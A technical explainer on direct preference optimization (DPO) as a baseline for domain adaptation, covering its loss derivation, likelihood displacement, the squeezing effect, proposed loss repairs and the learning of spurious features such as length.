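# Direct preference optimization as a baseline for improving domain-specific competence

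## How DPO works and what it is asked to do as a baseline

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to fit a model to human preferences, and tested it on film-review sentiment, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue. DPO has since become a common baseline, an established method that a new one has to beat, in research on domain adaptation and self-improvement. Domain adaptation aims to make a model better in a specialised field such as medicine or law. In self-improvement, a model trains on data that it generated or judged itself.

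A baseline is informative only if it could have succeeded at the task. If a task requires facts the model has never seen, and DPO cannot teach facts, then beating DPO is easy and proves little. If the model already knows the facts but fails to produce them, DPO may be a strong competitor, and beating it is more meaningful. Interpreting the comparison therefore requires knowing what DPO can change in a model, which depends partly on its loss function.

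### The training methods around DPO

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms. A log-probability of −20 means a probability of about two in a billion, and the log-probability rises towards zero as the answer becomes more likely.

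Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Continued pretraining extends this training to more plain text, usually from one domain, to add new knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts.

DPO also needs preference pairs and a reference model. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, a chosen answer that an annotator or automatic judge preferred and a rejected one. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT model, and DPO measures all change against it.

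DPO was meant to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fine-tune a model with SFT, then collect human preferences between pairs of its answers. They use these preferences to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs another network, a critic, to estimate an answer's expected score.

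### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the goal of that last RLHF stage. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model generates. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. The setting β determines the penalty per unit of drift.

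This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term, dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the goal into minimising the average of

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\;-\;\log\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The square bracket holds the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them a proper distribution, and the expression becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, apart from a constant. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is

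$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting sharper. With β = 0.1, if an answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 7.4. But the formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer.

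Rafailov and colleagues got round this obstacle by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward can thus be expressed through the model that is optimal for it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The last step links rewards to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on the difference in reward, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so the troublesome $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Dropping it loses nothing, since two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent term imply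 the same preferences and the same optimal model.

What remains is a formula for the probability of each recorded preference that contains only the model and its reference. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big\{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\}-\beta\,\big\{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big\}\Big)\Big]$$

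Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with trainable parameters θ. The first pair of braces holds the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer under that model, and the second holds the same gap under the reference model. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, write the same loss more compactly. They define the margin Δ of a pair as the first gap minus the second, which is how far training has moved the gap. The loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

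The gradient shows what a training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The first term moves the model in the same direction as SFT on the chosen answer would, and DPO adds the second term.

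The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals one half for every pair at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. It approaches 1 for pairs that the model has moved in the wrong direction and 0 as the margin grows, so training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet separated. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

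β enters twice. It scales the whole step, and it determines how soon a pair stops mattering: the weight falls to one tenth at a margin of about 22 when β is 0.1, but already at about 4.4 when β is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### A worked example

Take one pair and set β to 0.1. The table gives its log-probabilities before and after training.

| | Reference model | After training | Change |
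|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −20 | −25 | −5 |
| Rejected answer | −22 | −40 | −18 |
| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | 2 | 15 | 13 |

Training on this pair has gone well by the measure that DPO optimises. The margin has risen from 0 to 13, and the loss has fallen from $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or 0.693, to $-\log\sigma(1.3)$, or about 0.24. The pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.21.

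Yet the chosen answer is now $e^{5}$, or about 148, times less likely than before. The margin grew because the rejected answer fell much further, by a factor of about 66 million. If training had ended at log-probabilities of −15 and −30 instead, the margin and the loss would have been the same, but the chosen answer would have become 148 times *more* likely. The loss can therefore fall whether the chosen answer becomes more or less likely. Researchers use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answer becomes less likely even as the margin grows. This matters for domain training because the chosen answer is often the only place in the data where the correct fact appears. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers, about which the pair contains no information.

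### Three meanings of "better at a domain"

A model that scores higher on medical questions after training may have new facts in its weights, or it may more reliably produce facts that were already there. It may also give answers with the same factual content as before that only look more expert because they have the length, layout and vocabulary of a specialist's.

The cleanest tests of the first kind use facts that cannot have been in the pretraining data. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, after their model's training cutoff, and wrote questions about them. The model answered none correctly before the additional training, so any later success had to come from that training.

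The distinction between having a fact and producing it has a simple expression. Yamamoto and Kawahara write the probability of a correct answer as a product:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]=\underbrace{\Pr[\text{stored}]}_{\text{storage}}\times\underbrace{\Pr[\text{produced when asked}\mid\text{stored}]}_{\text{access}}$$

If a model stores 80% of the facts in a test and produces 70% of those when asked, its accuracy is 56%. Producing 90% of the stored facts would raise accuracy to 72% without the model learning any new ones. Producing all of them would raise it to 80%, and any further gain would require the model to store more facts.

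Models have a good deal of room to improve at recalling facts they already store, at least for widely documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the original passage up to the missing name. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, with different wordings and in both directions. A model might say, for example, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that missing facts call for changes to pretraining, whereas recall failures point to post-training,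 which includes DPO.

This result is encouraging for DPO, but only indirectly, because the study did not train any models and its proposed remedy is a suggestion. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so a small open model may well have stored less about a narrow specialty than GPT-5 has stored from Wikipedia. The balance between missing knowledge and failed recall has to be measured for each model and domain.

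The product formula also doesn't account for correct answers that a model reaches by reasoning from other facts, or by guessing on a multiple-choice test, without having stored the fact in question. Nor does it account for skills, such as choosing the right statistical test or working from symptoms to a diagnosis, which make up much of domain-specific competence. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore run separate experiments on learning skills and on acquiring knowledge. Better use of a skill the model already has is more like access than storage, but a list of stored facts would not include that skill.

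Style can dominate what DPO learns, even though the formula has no term for it. In an example from Yamamoto and Kawahara's training data, the question is how the last man on Earth responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers correctly pick option C, but the chosen answer has 76 words and the rejected one has 116. They differ only in length and wording, so a DPO step on this pair lowers the probability of a correct answer for reasons unrelated to its content. The loss has no term for truth either, so correctness affects training only to the extent that it separates chosen from rejected answers.

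Style can also distort the evaluation. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 judge summaries with a simple prompt, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A domain model that has learned to write longer answers could therefore score higher with such a judge without having gained any knowledge.

Format and access are harder to separate, because a format that leaves room for reasoning can change which facts a model recalls. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. When a gain comes with longer answers, only checking the facts can show whether the model's access to them improved or just its format changed.

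### What the inventors of DPO had in mind

Rafailov and colleagues described preference learning as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". In this account, the model already has the knowledge, and preferences determine which part of it the model shows. They observed that a model trained on text from many people absorbs bad habits along with good ones. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but its own code should resemble the best in its training data, however rare that is. A model should also know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers.

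In the original DPO experiments, a sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, and GPT-4, with some human checks, compared the summaries and dialogue answers with reference texts. DPO did well by these measures. Its summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. None of the tests measured whether a model had learned a fact or become more accurate in a specialised field. Using DPO to improve domain-specific competence therefore goes beyond the problem it was designed to solve.

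DPO's intended use does not establish a limit on what it can teach. One half of the DPO gradient is the SFT gradient on the chosen answer, so nothing in the formula prevents training from teaching a fact in that answer. The closed-form solution does not rule this out either, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. A language model gives almost every string of words at least a tiny probability, so a large enough reward can in principle make an unfamiliar answer likely.

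Yamamoto and Kawahara argue mathematically for the opposite, that DPO changes access while leaving storage roughly intact. The ideal solution's KL divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in average reward divided by β, so it cannot lie far from that model. They also assume that storage depends on the parameters only through the model's output probabilities and changes smoothly with them, so a small divergence allows only a small change in storage.

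This argument is less decisive than it appears, because it rests on Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of *any* answer and so restrains access as well as storage. The argument separates the two only if storage is less sensitive than access, which is the point in question. The bound also concerns the ideal solution, and Yamamoto and Kawahara themselves point out that a model trained for too long can overshoot it. Experiments are needed to determine whether DPO changes storage, access or style.

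### Why DPO became the method to beat

DPO is a popular baseline largely because it is simple to implement and takes relatively little compute. The loss takes a few lines of code, and training requires neither a reward model nor generating answers from the model. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which cuts peak memory use by about half, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6* from a course on RLHF. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the separate reward model used in RLHF requires substantial computing resources and high-quality preference data, and that this scales poorly across domains. These requirements are especially hard to meet in specialised fields, where qualified annotators are scarce.

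The data for DPO can also be easy to obtain. Rafailov and colleagues envisaged sampling two answers from the reference model and having a person choose the better one, but they also reused existing public datasets. Lambert reports that AI feedback works just as well as human feedback, and that most modern DPO relies on preferences labelled by a strong model. Yamamoto and Kawahara pair a known correct answer with whatever answer their model generates for the same question. A self-improvement experiment that already generates and scores several answers per prompt has nearly everything required for a DPO comparison.

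DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset. The data is often off-policy, meaning that the answers come from another model, a person or an earlier version of the model. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, sampled from the model as it changes. Training on a fixed dataset can only correct the mistakes in that dataset, and Lambert considers DPO's performance ceiling slightly lower for this reason. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still apply DPO to reasoning traces after SFT. Lambert says that DPO leads to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

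The usual alternatives to DPO are continued pretraining and SFT, which are the standard ways to build a domain model, as *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) notes. Specialised models such as BioBERT, SciBERT and Legal-BERT owe their reported gains to text from their fields. Continued pretraining and SFT train the model to reproduce correct material, whereas DPO's preference pairs also include a wrong answer to avoid.

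Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, an automatic check scores them, and training favours the answers that score well relative to their group. This comparison replaces PPO's critic and saves considerable resources. GRPO still requires generating many answers during training, and it needs a check that can identify correct ones. Such checks are easy to write for arithmetic but much harder to write for clinical summaries.

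Self-distillation is the newest of the common alternatives to DPO. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question with an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a tool-use task, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given a demonstration. At 3 billion parameters, the teacher was too weak to help, and the method did worse than SFT.

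Self-distillation needs no preference pairs and no automatic check, but it is slow because the student has to generate answers. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a later study of the same family of methods, describes the training signal as "powerful yet fragile".

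## Theory: what the DPO loss rewards and what it leaves free

The DPO loss depends on a preference pair only through its margin. It therefore does not determine where probability goes when both answers lose some of it, or which of the many differences between the answers the model learns from. Theoretical results on each point show limits to what an expert's corrections can teach a model.

### Likelihood displacement

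Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, after several other groups had observed it. They also asked which answers gain the probability that chosen answers lose. They call displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements as prompts, and the model replied with a single token to show whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred token, then applied DPO to one prompt with one pair of tokens. The preferred token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Yes"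 over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, so the answer's meaning hardly changed.

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has another such list, the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

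A DPO step on two single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{+}-W_{-}$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle$$

Tokens that appear in neither response can therefore gain probability. For example, each token's unembedding might be a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the update follows their difference, which is +1. A step of size 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from that of "No" and 2 from that of "Never". This raises "No" by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" by 2 relative to "No".

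Real unembeddings have many dimensions and also change during training. Razin and colleagues analysed this case in a simplified model that treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable. They prove that the chosen token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its unembedding aligns with the rejected token's. The same happens the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the chosen unembedding minus the rejected one.

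For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along each answer matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k},\;\sum_{k} h^{-}_{k}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}\Big\|^{2}$$

Here $h^{+}_{k}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen answer, and $h^{-}_{k}$ is the corresponding embedding for the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

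To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and selected five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more displacement occurred, with no exceptions. Chosen answers in the highest-scoring groups became much less likely, while those in the lowest-scoring groups became somewhat more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

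Razin and colleagues showed the practical harm by training two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model's scores determined which one was preferred. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Training had moved probability from both refusals to answers that complied. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because refusal was the only goal of the training. Using on-policy data, meaning answers the models had written themselves, did not prevent it.

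Such damage is probably not typical of DPO. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign.

Their fix is to filter the data. After adjusting the CHES score for length, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Discarding this much data is a serious drawback in a specialised field. A team that had paid clinicians to label 2,000 pairs would have 100 to 300 left.

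Another common repair adds a likelihood term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, weighted by λ. Unlike DPO's push to raise that answer's probability, it does not fade as the margin grows. It prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates further. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) object in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that such terms are ad hoc and add another setting to tune. The term also makes the model imitate everything in the chosen answer more strongly, including its style.

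### The squeezing effect

The softmax function can also move probability in unwanted ways. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability to whichever answer was already most likely.

Once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the rejected answer reaches positions that the chosen answer does not. At these positions, DPO pushes the rejected token down without favoring any particular token to replace it. Suppose there are four possible tokens, and the rejected one, D, has probability 0.02. The gradient of D's log-probability is 1 minus D's probability for D's logit, and minus the token's own probability for each other logit. A step of size 1 against this gradient lowers D's logit by 0.98 and raises each other logit by that token's current probability.

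| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C, a good answer | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.05 |
| D, the rejected token | 0.02 | −0.98 | 0.004 |

A's probability rises by about 0.106. Only 0.016 of that comes from D, and the rest comes from B and C, which no annotator rejected. The good answer loses more than a third of its probability because a different mistake became less likely.

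Ren (2025) explains this intuitively in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A token's probability is its exponentiated logit divided by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all tokens, so it falls when its own logit falls or when the sum grows. Raising the largest logit increases the sum most efficiently, because the exponential is steepest there.

The outcome is different if the rejected token was likely to begin with. If A had been the rejected token, the same step would have lowered its probability from 0.70 to about 0.60 and raised all the others, including C's to about 0.10. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy data. A model's own mistakes are relatively likely under that model, so making them less likely raises the probability of alternatives. Mistakes from another model or a person may already be very unlikely, and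 lowering their probability further mostly raises that of the output the model already favours.

When both halves of the DPO gradient act in the same context, however, squeezing disappears. The chosen half contributes 1 minus the token's probability for the chosen logit, and minus each token's probability for the rest. Subtracting the rejected half cancels all the probabilities:

$$\nabla_{\text{logits}}\big(\log p_w-\log p_l\big)=e_w-e_l$$

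Here $e_w$ and $e_l$ are vectors with a 1 at the chosen or rejected token and zeros elsewhere. The chosen logit rises by 1, the rejected logit falls by 1 and the others do not change. If C were the chosen token and D the rejected one, the probability of C would rise from 0.08 to about 0.19, and that of A would fall to about 0.62.

In a single context where training can adjust each logit independently, the chosen token therefore always becomes more likely. Displacement requires shared parameters or longer answers. "No" and "Never" compete in a single context, but both logits depend on the same hidden embedding, so a training step that changes the embedding also changes the logit for "Yes". In longer answers, the contexts become different, as in Ren's example of one answer that begins "I think" and another that begins "I don't believe". The two halves act in the same context only at the first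 word, and the cancellation weakens with every token after that.

Ren tested whether the effect accumulates, using a small model with 16 tokens that predicted each token from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and of equal length, so the data favored no particular token. Training on the chosen sequences alone flattened the model's predictions, while training on both strongly concentrated probability on a few tokens.

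Language models show a similar pattern. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of answer during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen one, and none became more likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured where the probability went in Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.9 and that of rejected answers by 26.4, so the margin between them grew by 14.5. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9.

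### Repairs to the loss

Mouiche and Bahi's own repair weakens the push on a rejected answer once that answer is already unlikely. They compute the geometric mean $s$ of its token probabilities and multiply the rejected term in the loss by a gate:

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

When the average token probability is 0.2, the gate is about 0.99, so training proceeds almost as usual. The gate falls to 0.5 at a probability of 0.1 and to 0.007 near zero. It also makes the loss level off later, so training pushes up the chosen answer's probability for longer.

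They compared the gate with several alternatives. Extended SFT, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, adds to the SFT data before DPO begins. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term for all pairs, IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the model's implied rewards to a fixed target. The table gives the changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
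|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest margins seriously damaged both chosen and unrelated answers, so a larger margin is not evidence of better training. The gate did best, but Cal-DPO came close without one, so gating is not the only way to stop the collapse. The gate's effect also depends on its threshold. When Mouiche and Bahi combined it with extended SFT and a threshold of 0.03, the gate hardly activated on this model, and the log-probability of chosen answers fell by 5.4. Their evidence, log-probabilities and pairwise judgements of answers, does not establish that a gated model gets more facts right.

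Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO derives. KL belongs to a family of divergences that each apply a function $f$ to the ratio $t$ between an answer's new probability and its reference probability. For KL, $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. They prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward, the best solution to that problem cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its reference value.

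Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. It amounts to DPO with each answer's β divided by $t$. If an answer's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise forum posts, using either DPO or SquaredPO, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's summaries with the original model's. DPO won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch (a full pass over the data), 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO therefore prevented the damage from overtraining, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary to prevent displacement, but they have not shown that it is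 sufficient.

Another remedy changes the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that pushing an answer's probability down makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Its method slows this growth by computing each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights, which adds almost no computation. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it made chosen answers more likely and stopped the model's most confident answers from gaining probability. The direction of the shift matters because, for rejected answers, the standard direction makes squeezing worse.

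Weakening the push on rejected answers to protect the chosen ones could also make DPO generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on chosen answers from its downward push on rejected ones. On prompts like those in training, the downward push had no clear effect on what the model ended up learning. It did affect learning on unfamiliar prompts later in training, and it may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT in generalising.

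### When two answers differ by one term

In a specialised field, a correct and an incorrect answer often differ by a single term. Suppose two answers are identical except that the chosen one diagnoses hypokalaemia (too little potassium in the blood) and the rejected one hyperkalaemia (too much). The gradient terms for the two answers cancel exactly on the tokens before the diagnosis, because the tokens and their contexts are the same. They nearly cancel on the tokens after it, because the words are the same and their contexts differ only in the diagnosis. Most of the training signal therefore falls on the diagnosis, where an expert would want it.

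If each diagnosis were one token with a free logit, the correct one would be certain to gain probability. In a real model, two such closely related terms may have similar unembeddings, and the chosen token loses probability under that condition. A gain for "low potassium" would then be harmless, but a gain for a third diagnosis would not. This is an inference from the theory, because Razin and colleagues' main experiments used opinions, general instructions and unsafe requests rather than diagnoses. Their result on edit distance is also a reason not to assume that near-identical texts always cause displacement.

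Squeezing is a greater risk when the rejected answer is a separate text, such as another model's attempt. In contexts that occur only in the rejected answer, the model's most probable continuation gains probability and less probable ones lose it, and shared parameters can carry the change to similar contexts. If the most probable continuation is correct, this may improve access to a fact the model has already stored. But if it is a common misconception and the correct term is a less probable token, such as the one with a probability of 0.08, training makes the misconception more likely and the correct term less likely.

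### How DPO learns features that do not matter

Even if the chosen answer does become more likely, the model may have learned the wrong lesson from it. To see why, describe each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as whether it names the right diagnosis, how long it is and whether it uses bullet points. In a log-linear model, an answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, so each feature has a weight in θ. Write $d=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$ for the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\delta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change in weights since training began. The margin is then $\delta\cdot d$, and the DPO loss becomes

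$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta\cdot d)\big]$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. At the start of training δ is zero, every pair has a weight of one half, and the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\,\Big|_{\delta=0}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d]$$

The first step therefore changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature, whether the feature caused the preference or only accompanied it.

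In a hypothetical set of 1,000 medical preference pairs, 300 have the right diagnosis only in the chosen answer, and in the other 700 the answers are both right or both wrong. Bullet points appear only in the chosen answer in 600 pairs and only in the rejected one in 100. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers is therefore 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for bullet points, so the first training step adds about 1.7 times as much weight to the layout as to the diagnosis.

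The same calculation applies to a real language model near the start of training, with the gradients of its log-probabilities in place of the features. Although the model is not log-linear, small changes in its parameters at that stage change its log-probabilities almost linearly.

Later steps could in principle remove the unwanted weight. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that they generally don't. They call a feature spurious if it predicts preferences in the training data without affecting an answer's quality. While margins remain small, training settles where

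$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\,d^{\top}\big]\,\delta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[d]$$

A spurious feature usually has a non-zero weight in the solution if its average differs between chosen and rejected answers. Even if the averages are equal, it can receive some of the weight that belongs to a useful feature if the two features are correlated.

More data of the same kind does not fix a model's reliance on spurious features. Moya and colleagues split the error after training into a part caused by the limited sample and a part caused by correlations that change between training and use. Only the first part shrinks as the dataset grows. The reliance is harmless until the spurious feature stops predicting quality. In medicine, for example, bullet points might accompany correct answers in the training pairs, but they would not help the model choose between the options of an exam question, which all have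 the same layout.

Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model that chose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality during training. After DPO, the model chose correctly in 92% of cases when the correlations held, 74% when they were suppressed and 64% when they were reversed. Because the set-up was artificial, it was possible to know which features were spurious, which is hard to determine in natural preference data.

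### Length as the best-known case

Researchers have long observed that models trained on preferences become verbose. If annotators or automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones, and DPO learns to favor length from the first step.

Length also affects the margin in a way other features do not, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 50. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the chosen answer gains 10 and the rejected one 5. The margin grows by 5 even though training has favoured neither answer per token.

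If the lengths are reversed, so that the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 100, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1 reduces the chosen answer's total by 5 and the rejected one's by 10. The margin again grows by 5, but this time the chosen answer becomes less likely. Length bias and likelihood displacement can therefore share a cause. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

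An obvious fix is to normalise the reward by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The uniform change in both examples would then leave the margin at zero. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, does this. Pipano and colleagues describe it as DPO with a β that depends only on an answer's length and stays fixed throughout training. Unlike the β in SquaredPO, this β therefore does not change when a chosen answer starts to lose probability.

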